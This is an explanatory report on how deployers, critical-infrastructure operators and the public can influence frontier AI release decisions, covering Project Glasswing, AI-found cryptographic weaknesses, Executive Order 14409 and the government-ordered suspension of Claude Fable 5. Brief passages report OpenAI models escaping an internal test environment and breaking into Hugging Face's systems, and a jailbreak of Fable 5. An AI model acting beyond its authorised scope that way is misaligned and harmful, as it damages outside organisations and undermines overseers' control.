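# Giving affected organisations a say in frontier AI decisions: current mechanisms, their limits and precedents from other industries

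## Who is affected by frontier AI decisions and what a say in them can mean

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They decide when to train a new model, what to use it for internally, and when to offer it to others or withdraw it. Many of the consequences fall on organisations that had no part in these decisions. For example, a bank may have built the model into its fraud checks, and a water company may have to defend its pumps against hackers who use it.

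On 19 November 2026 seven large American companies (FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines) launched America's AI Deployer Council to seek a bigger say in AI policy. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model in its own operations but did not build it. *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* (Mills, 2026), a report on the launch for the news site Axios, quotes the council's open letter, in which the companies complain that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation".

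### What the deployers are asking for

In the lines of the letter that Mills quoted, the companies that use AI ask for a part in writing the policies that govern it. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, made two more specific complaints to Mills. In her account he proposed no particular remedy, so reading his complaints as requests takes a little inference.

One is about information. AI companies have to report incidents to regulators, Bailey said, but nothing requires them to tell the businesses that run on their models. A business could keep using a model for weeks after the developer had told a regulator about a problem with it.

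The other is about withdrawal. Bailey worried about a "kill switch", where someone abruptly shuts a model down after a safety incident and causes an emergency at every company that has built it into a critical system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had recently been suspended, which, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, proved that Washington could turn off the strongest models overnight.

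None of these requests would give affected organisations a vote on whether a model is released. Policymakers decide who helps write the rules, and that role concerns general policy rather than any particular model. A developer could fully meet the other two requests and still release any model it chose on the planned date. The request about withdrawal can also conflict with safety, because the faster a developer shuts down a dangerous model, the less warning its customers get.

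These companies were only partly left out. The 2024 member list of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run forum, includes the tractor maker Deere & Company and the bank Citigroup (NIST, 2024). JPMorgan Chase submitted its views on the federal AI Action Plan in 2025 (PYMNTS, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*), but its response was one of more than 10,000, according to The Conference Board.

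When the Trump administration was preparing its voluntary framework for frontier models in the summer of 2026, it discussed the draft with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. On 29 September the same five companies and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*. No company signed as a deployer. Days later President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public-interest groups and infrastructure providers, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no indication of what authority it would have. The deployers'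 complaint is fair if it means that they could comment like everyone else but were absent when officials and developers discussed drafts.

### JPMorgan's other route

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has been building up a second organisation, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. It brings together critical-infrastructure operators, which are organisations that run services society depends on, such as power, water, payments, telecoms or transport. The alliance launched in February 2026, when some of these operators were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). JPMorgan, Mastercard and AT&T were early members. Four of the nine founders were power companies, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*.

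In July Dimon began calling and writing to other chief executives to turn the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure towards AI. He contacted more than 40 companies, according to two people familiar with the effort cited in *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*, an August Reuters story carried by CNA. By 29 September the alliance (2026) said it had nearly fifty companies in six sectors, with Dimon as chair. In late November the alliance (2026) added chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare, food and chemicals.

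The alliance's published aims are mostly about defence. Its members want to understand the cyber risk that language models create, fix vulnerabilities, make open-source code safer and recover faster from attacks. They also want to keep in close contact with the administration and Congress and promote "sound public policy". In guidance issued in November, the alliance asked operators' executives which services they must protect first, how quickly they can act on a serious weakness, whether they have tested their recovery and who is accountable for the remaining risks, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The published aims do not include asking developers to consult anyone or to wait.

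The alliance may struggle to go further than that because its members also include the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and Google is a frontier developer.

### Six decisions about a model

An outsider might want to be heard at several points, including release, the one most people mention. These points come in roughly this order.

The developer first trains the model, committing computing power and deciding what the model should become good at. Internal use follows, when the company's staff and automated systems start to work with the model and the company tests it. The developer may then run a preview, which gives a limited group of outsiders early access, before releasing the model to customers or to everyone. It may later restrict the model, by narrowing who may use it or what it will do for them, or withdraw it from service. Preview, release, restriction and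 withdrawal are all release decisions, unlike training and internal use, because each determines which outsiders can use the model and how.

A company's internal use of its AI models can affect other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the two was an unreleased research system. Britain's AI Security Institute later said, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, that harm can come from capable agents acting beyond their authorised scope in an internal research setting, as well as from people misusing public models. A right to be heard only at release would come too late for an organisation in Hugging Face's position.

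The developer takes all six decisions today, though government is involved in some of them. Mills reported that American officials encourage companies to share information about coming models before a wide release and can weigh the risks. The Fable 5 case showed that a government can also force a withdrawal. According to TechCentral, the heads of the AI companies broadly accept that Washington should have a role but differ over who should hold the authority: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Both arguments are between developers and the state, and the role of a hospital or a water company is a separate question.

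### Four groups that want different things

Deployers have a contract with a developer, directly or through an intermediary, and are responsible for what the model does when they use it, even though they did not fully build the system and cannot fully inspect it. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* gives the examples of a hospital with a clinical decision-support tool, a retailer with a customer-facing agent and a payroll provider for small businesses. Some in the industry accept that responsibility is shared. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented in London on 4 December 2026 to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, state that developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles are not meant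 to shape regulation, but deployers that share responsibility for a system have a reasonable case for being given information about it.

Downstream providers build AI products on another company's model and sell them. EU law classes them separately from deployers, and they have had their own lobby in Washington for longer. The AI Integrators Council (2025) launched in June 2025 with Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Salesforce, Twilio and three others. Its executive director, Wes McClelland, told Axios (2025) that policy proposals too often lacked a nuanced view of the AI ecosystem. These companies care a good deal about which duties fall on them and which fall on the model's maker. If a model is suddenly withdrawn, they lose their supplier and have to explain the disruption to their own customers.

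Critical-infrastructure operators may also be deployers, but a stronger hacking model in the wrong hands threatens a power company whether or not it has bought an AI subscription. Organisations and people that bear a model's effects without having a contract with its developer are affected third parties. An operator in this position has no account manager to call and no terms of service to invoke. According to CNA's sources, recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states were one reason for Dimon's outreach, although the sources did not attribute those attacks to any particular AI model.

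The public is the largest group and the hardest to represent. People use the models, work alongside them, and depend on services that models can help run or break. No single body speaks for all of them, and those that try vary widely. The signatories of a coalition statement published by the AI Now Institute include a legal-aid society, a clean-air group and a disability-rights fund. Consumer, fair-housing and civil-liberties organisations and an association of voice actors signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

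A seat for one of these groups does not necessarily serve the others. When criminals use a model to attack water systems, the operators want it restricted immediately, while an airline that schedules its crews with the same model wants several weeks' warning before any restriction. Mills reported that the seven companies on the Deployer Council also hope to make a better case for the benefits of AI to a sceptical public. That is a legitimate aim for companies that have invested in the technology, but sceptical members of the public would be unlikely to choose them as representatives.

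### From notice to a binding say

"A say" can mean anything from an email to a veto. An invented example helps to keep the forms apart.

A hypothetical regional water utility serves 200,000 people. Three employees look after its computers, and its pumps run on controllers bought fifteen years ago. It uses no AI. A frontier developer has trained a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, including in the kind of software those controllers run, and plans to release it in six weeks. If the utility has no say at all, it learns about the model from the news.

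Notice means that the utility is told about a decision or an incident but has no right to influence it. Six weeks' notice gives a utility enough time to disconnect some controllers from the internet and press the manufacturer for a fix, provided that the notice describes what the model can do. But a warning sent to thousands of utilities will probably reach some attackers too, and more useful detail makes a leak more dangerous.

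Under consultation, the developer asks for the utility's views and may then disregard them. The utility might explain that it can only replace controllers in winter, when demand is low, and the developer might release the model in June anyway. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct with proposed constraints on how it trains and deploys models, as Daws (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Consultation can still reveal things that a developer did not know. Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* argues that workers can often see a threat to their jobs or rights in a planned system before its makers do.

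Notice-and-comment is a stricter American procedure for making government rules. An agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and has to answer the significant ones. If an agency drafted a rule on how much warning developers owe to infrastructure operators, the utility could object that six weeks was too short, and the agency would have to answer that objection. The government had no such duty to answer the 10,000 responses on the AI Action Plan, since it had only requested information. The procedure covers general rules, so it would not give the utility a hearing on this particular model.

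Standing is a legal right to bring a complaint or take part in a proceeding because one is affected. Our utility could use it to put evidence about its controllers in front of an agency or a court and get a decision with reasons, though it could lose. Standing helps only if there is a proceeding to join, and there usually isn't one when a company decides alone.

A reserved seat is a place on a decision-making or advisory body kept for a named group of affected parties. The utility itself would almost certainly not hold the seat, which would go to someone else from the water sector, possibly from a much larger company. AI by All's October 2026 open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asks for this kind of seat when it calls for "meaningful and permanent representation" for civil society and Indigenous peoples on the prime minister's AI council. A seat's value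 depends on the body's powers and on how many other members it has.

A binding say is a vote, veto or ruling that the decision-maker must follow. If every water utility had a veto, no model with hacking ability would be released, so this power normally goes to a body that decides on behalf of many. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes something close to a binding say. Under the proposal, 100 randomly selected citizens would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out the values a model should follow. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The say would not be fully binding, because a developer could refuse and give up the contracts. It would also cover only how models behave, not when they are released.

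These forms range from legally weak to legally strong, but the stronger ones are not always more useful. The water utility would benefit more from six weeks' notice and a precise description of the weakness than from a voting seat on a committee that meets the month after release.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

The say that affected organisations have therefore depends on six things: who is heard, on which decision, when, with what information, how much weight their input carries, and who pays for their participation.

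The first is partly about who is missing, since a body can be full of affected companies and include no small ones. A body meant to serve the public can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees, and including that industry's large customers is not an obvious safeguard. The second and third are easy to confuse, but a utility might have a say on the right decision and get it too late, after the developer has promised the model to customers. Without information, the rest often matters little, because nobody can object sensibly to a model whose abilities they don't know. The forms described above differ in force.

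Expense gets the least attention. JPMorgan can assign a team of specialists to review a developer's technical documents and send its chief executive to Washington. Contractor's *Water Infrastructure Investment Could Generate $2.5 Million per $1 Million Invested* points out that water systems in small and rural communities may struggle to recruit and keep qualified staff. For the invented utility, preparing evidence for a hearing would take one of its three computer staff away from the pumps for a month. Even if a warning comes in time, the utility still has to buy new controllers, and its customers will pay for them unless someone else agrees to.

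## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for chosen infrastructure operators

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The company judged it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave a chosen group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

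Besides getting notice, these organisations could run the model on their own systems, while everyone else could only read about it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that some people had already read about it in a draft blog post that leaked through a misconfigured content management system.

### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and most sell software, hardware or security products. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank, and the list includes no power company, water company or hospital. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Many partners had already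 been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. These covered running the model, but partners had to find the engineers to check its results and repair the software. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, and maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate programme. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

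Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is the company's own count of flaws found, whether or not they had been fixed. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them, and that many partners had started using the model to write patches too.

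On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new partners included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic admitted had not been well represented at first. It chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access to the model.

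The hypothetical water utility from the previous section, with 200,000 customers, would probably not pass that test. The manufacturer of its pump controllers might, and starting there makes sense because one fix can protect thousands of utilities. But the utility would still have to install the fix, and a manufacturer may no longer issue updates for fifteen-year-old controllers.

On 6 October, Anthropic changed how organisations get access. Security teams can now apply to an enlarged Cyber Verification Program instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The program has three levels of access, and Glasswing's members move to the one called Specialized Access.

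### What the partners could influence

Neither announcement gives partners a vote on wider release or a right to be consulted about it. In June Anthropic wrote that conversations within the software industry and with governments had "informed" how it expanded the programme. This is some evidence that outsiders influenced who got the model next, but only weak evidence that they influenced when or in what form everyone else would get it.

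Anthropic made general access conditional on safeguards robust enough to stop people misusing the model's hacking abilities, and it would judge for itself whether that condition was met. It said that, to its knowledge, no developer had built such safeguards yet. Partners may have affected the timing indirectly, since a backlog of 10,000 serious flaws is a reason to wait. They were not neutral advisers on timing, because those that sell security products could gain commercially from a long head start.

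In its April announcement, the company suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might be best suited to carry on the work in the medium term.

### The argument over selective access

Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, argued at a panel in Washington on 3 June that companies should not make access decisions alone, because those decisions affect the public interest. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) quotes his call for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", without which organisations that matter to infrastructure security might be left out. The other panellists broadly agreed that the existing system was not good enough.

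Access is only part of the difficulty for small operators. Garg pointed out that an organisation has to run the model, confirm what it finds, decide what to fix first and then patch at scale, and that many cannot. Rural telephone and internet companies are especially badly placed to do this, and access would achieve little for them unless someone also paid for the staff.

Open-source maintainers have a related problem, because a model can produce reports faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an example from the company's own encryption research. Mythos Preview took about a week to develop one result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model's usage alone cost roughly $100,000. Few volunteer projects have that much money, and a large batch of unverified reports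 could burden them as much as it helps.

Operators outside the United States depend on both Anthropic and the US government for access, so a company that Anthropic approves could still lose it if the government intervenes. All the named launch partners were American, and the June expansion reached organisations in only about 15 countries. The Trump administration then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models, as Regan reported for CNN that month.

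The argument against wider access is that it would also arm attackers. A criminal could use the model to find the same weaknesses a company would, and needs only one that nobody has fixed. If everyone got the model on the same day, organisations that patch slowly would be worse off than before. Anthropic's staggered access at least gives the makers of widely used software the model first.

How far this justifies keeping others out depends on how long the advantage lasts, and most estimates are short. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and that those developers might release them without safeguards. CyberScoop reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected such capabilities to be broadly available within the year. Daniel Castro, who heads the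 Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the Washington panel that China was three to six months behind.

A few months is not long to repair the world's software. Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE discussed the 30-day government review in an executive order the day after the order was issued. She thought a month might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders to deal with them. When the head start ended, organisations outside the programme would have only the repairs that had reached them by then.

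The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Garg objected to a company choosing in private, and did not ask Anthropic to release the model to everybody. A public body could restrict access just as tightly while publishing its criteria and hearing appeals from organisations it had turned down. It would have to be careful about naming the organisations it accepted, since attackers would like to know who has the model. On the evidence so far, there is a strong case for giving some organisations access first, but the main argument for letting the developer choose them is that nobody else was ready to do it.

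### The cryptography papers of November 2026

Anthropic also used its models to look for weaknesses in encryption itself. An early result, published in July, concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature method not yet in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners, and alerted the public mailing list of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when it published. The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

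That was fairly easy to handle. Anthropic said at the time that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness in encryption people already relied on, and that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

The next findings concerned post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST published standards for it in 2024, including ML-KEM, which helps two parties set up a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems faster than before, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses.

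Anthropic told cryptographers and the US government about the findings first. It disclosed them in November at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. It also sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the government, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). NPR disclosed that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

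Many of the researchers at the MIT meeting then appeared as members of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 specialists who advise on how to disclose a break in encryption and whom to tell. They had held the drafts since 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026), although the group's website did not attract public attention until the 29th.

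Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November and said that they had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and the review group agreed. The number of quantum operations needed to break current encryption this way would be at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), though the group thought it reasonable to expect improvements.

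Anthropic said that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind both standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in a different type. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption and to design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

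### The dispute over hints

By the time the papers came out, many people believed something much worse. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", but said it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the review group's website on X. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and some readers took it as a sign that an announcement was coming. Weis replied that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

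The denial did not stop the rumours. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects bank accounts and much else. Germany's cybersecurity agency began a review. Bitcoin fell to about $58,000 on the Monday, but it had been falling all month, so the rumours cannot fully explain the drop. Anthropic's shares rose 15.5 per cent the same day. Hours before publication, two Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials.

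Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, called the handling a circus and blamed both governments and AI companies for leaving the rumours unanswered, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*, a Swedish summary of CNN's reporting. Angry users on X accused Anthropic of building up excitement for almost two weeks and taking up days of security teams' time, according to ynet's *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת*. The rise in the share price gives that accusation some support, but it does not show that the company planned the rumours, and Weis's prompt denial is evidence against it.

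*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) defended the review group and put more of the blame on people who would not wait for the disclosure. In Knodel's view, the rumours threatened trust in secure communications more than the finding did. She also found it ironic that a group created to calm such episodes had helped set one off.

A short statement on 29 November that the work did not concern RSA would have spared many organisations a bad weekend. It would not have helped attackers, since the method had no practical use. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, said more or less this on the Monday morning, hours before Anthropic published. However, a company has a reason to hesitate: if it always denies harmless rumours, attackers will infer from its silence about the next one that the rumour is true.

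Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had proposed a longer-term remedy on 20 November. He asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. This would give outsiders some basis for judging a rumour.

### The unnamed discoveries of December

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) points out that the notice does not name any company, algorithm or finding.

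The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber director issued a milder statement. After consulting the companies, the three concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which is two sentences long and contains no details either.

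The agencies were more likely reacting to a separate, undisclosed finding than to Anthropic's papers, though the public evidence is not conclusive. The papers concern the standards to which the government wants everyone to move, so they would be a strange reason to hurry. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also suggested that there was something else. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote in a post quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, adding that he could not yet give all the details.

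### How ordinary vulnerability disclosure works

The usual procedure for a software flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and nobody publishes the details until the maintainers have confirmed the flaw and distributed a fix. Anthropic followed this procedure with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. For flaws not yet fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that hides the details now but will let the company prove later what it knew.

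The first step is harder with encryption. OpenBSD has maintainers who can change its code, whereas a standard such as ML-KEM is built into many products from different companies. NIST can revise the standard but cannot update the products. Anthropic approached cryptographers and the government about the lattice papers. In December the companies also approached the government, and at least one infrastructure company got a briefing, but a hospital using the affected encryption had no comparable place in the process.

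Confirmation also works differently, because a maintainer can usually test a reported bug on a computer, but nobody can run an attack that needs an impossibly large quantum computer. Outside specialists had to check the lattice papers' mathematics instead, and they published their verdict alongside Anthropic's. The December reassurance came from government agencies that had consulted the companies behind the discoveries, and other cryptographers could not check it because they lacked the details.

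The largest difference is that a small team can fix a bug in secret, while replacing encryption takes years and needs the cooperation of every organisation that uses it. American federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 for the rest. The government therefore has to tell people to start long before it can safely explain why. Waiting is also risky because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption.

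In December operators heard about the flaw earlier than they would in ordinary disclosure, but instead of a description of it and a patch, they received a list of tasks: find out where they use encryption, replace certificates, upgrade software and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be upgraded. Without a description of the flaw, a small utility would have to guess which systems to work on first.

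## Government review before release in the United States

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose for itself who would get access to a powerful hacking model first. On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic enlarged the programme, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a part in such choices. The order asks developers to show the government their strongest hacking models before giving them to anyone else.

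Developers influenced the order before Trump signed it. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, when an early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). Trump called off a signing in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, compared with 30 in the signed version, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

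### What the order sets up

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a framework.

The test is classified and measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

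Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so customers could wait much longer than a month for a model, although several news reports describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

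Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This limit applies only to section 3 and does not change the government's powers under other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an operator that thought the NSA had misjudged a model could not use the order to challenge the decision.

### A model's route through the review

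Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose new model can break into old pump controllers, decides to take part and asks the government to test the model during development. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with operators, so the water utility would not know that the test happened.

Officials can examine a covered model for up to 30 days under confidentiality rules. They might ask a water company what an attack on its pumps would do, but the order does not require this. CISA has a leading role in the framework and works to protect infrastructure, so operators' interests may get some indirect attention.

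An operator's earliest chance to be heard directly is when trusted partners are chosen. One purpose of early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so a large power company has a good argument for inclusion, though a small utility is unlikely to be invited. A partner that found the model could disable its equipment would presumably tell the developer and the government, but neither would have to delay the release or even reply.

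The developer then decides when to release the model more widely. Section 3 gives officials no power to stop the release and includes no procedure for resolving disagreements between them and the developer.

The public has no opportunity to comment at any of these stages, and the order does not require a hearing or a published result. The review also does not necessarily cover internal use, because the 30-day period depends on a plan to give the model to trusted partners. A developer could keep a model inside the company indefinitely without starting that period.

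Section 2, which covers defence, directs CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also tells CISA to set up or expand federal cybersecurity services. But the only grants it mentions are for applicants developing AI that detects software flaws, not for operators replacing old equipment.

### CAISI and the British institute

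The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body for AI models. It does require the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through CAISI's parent institute, NIST. According to BGR, this requirement was a late addition.

CAISI used to publish findings from its tests, which gave a hospital choosing a model a source of information independent of the company selling it. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that it had stopped by November. The article also said that CAISI had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently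 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

CAISI could use more money, since it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute is a research body that tests models with developers' cooperation, publishes some of its results and cannot block a release. It gives outsiders more information than CAISI now does, but no more power over the decision. The British institute's early access to models may also depend on Washington. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

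### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to two models without using the order. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that later sued for records.

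The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. Anthropic, which had seen a demonstration, understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but the government did not publish a competing account. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently alerted officials.

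The government did not publish the directive either, so its legal basis is partly inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. That power does not obviously cover a method of finding software flaws, and Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

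Anthropic's statement does not mention any consultation with customers, and ninety minutes would have left little time for it. The company also seems to have had little chance to object. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private organisations, but this did not prevent the suspension.

According to Protect Democracy, access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of "trusted partners" designated by government agencies, and neither the partners' names nor the selection criteria are public. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day but did not say why the government had changed its mind.

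The episode supports much of the fear of sudden withdrawal that John Bailey expressed on behalf of deployers. A model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable without warning on a Friday evening, because of a problem that customers could not assess, and they had no date for its return. A bank that had adapted its fraud checks to Fable 5 would have had to retest them on another model over the weekend.

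It is weaker evidence for Bailey's larger fear of an emergency at every company that depends on a model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and Fable 5 was so new that few companies would have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years, or against all of a developer's models at once, could do far more damage. Deployers can reduce that risk by keeping a tested alternative, but this costs money, and a small company may not have the staff.

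Bailey also does not say who operates the "kill switch". A contract requiring Anthropic to give customers 30 days' warning would not have helped here, because the company had to obey the government. To get warning of an order like this one, deployers would need both Commerce and the developer to be obliged to warn them.

The suspension made the review seem less voluntary, because it showed developers that Commerce could act against them if they refused to cooperate. Protect Democracy alleges that later in June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to vetted partners. On 29 June, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, which the order did not require.

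### Gold Eagle

Infrastructure operators have a clearer role in repairing software. Section 2 of the order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

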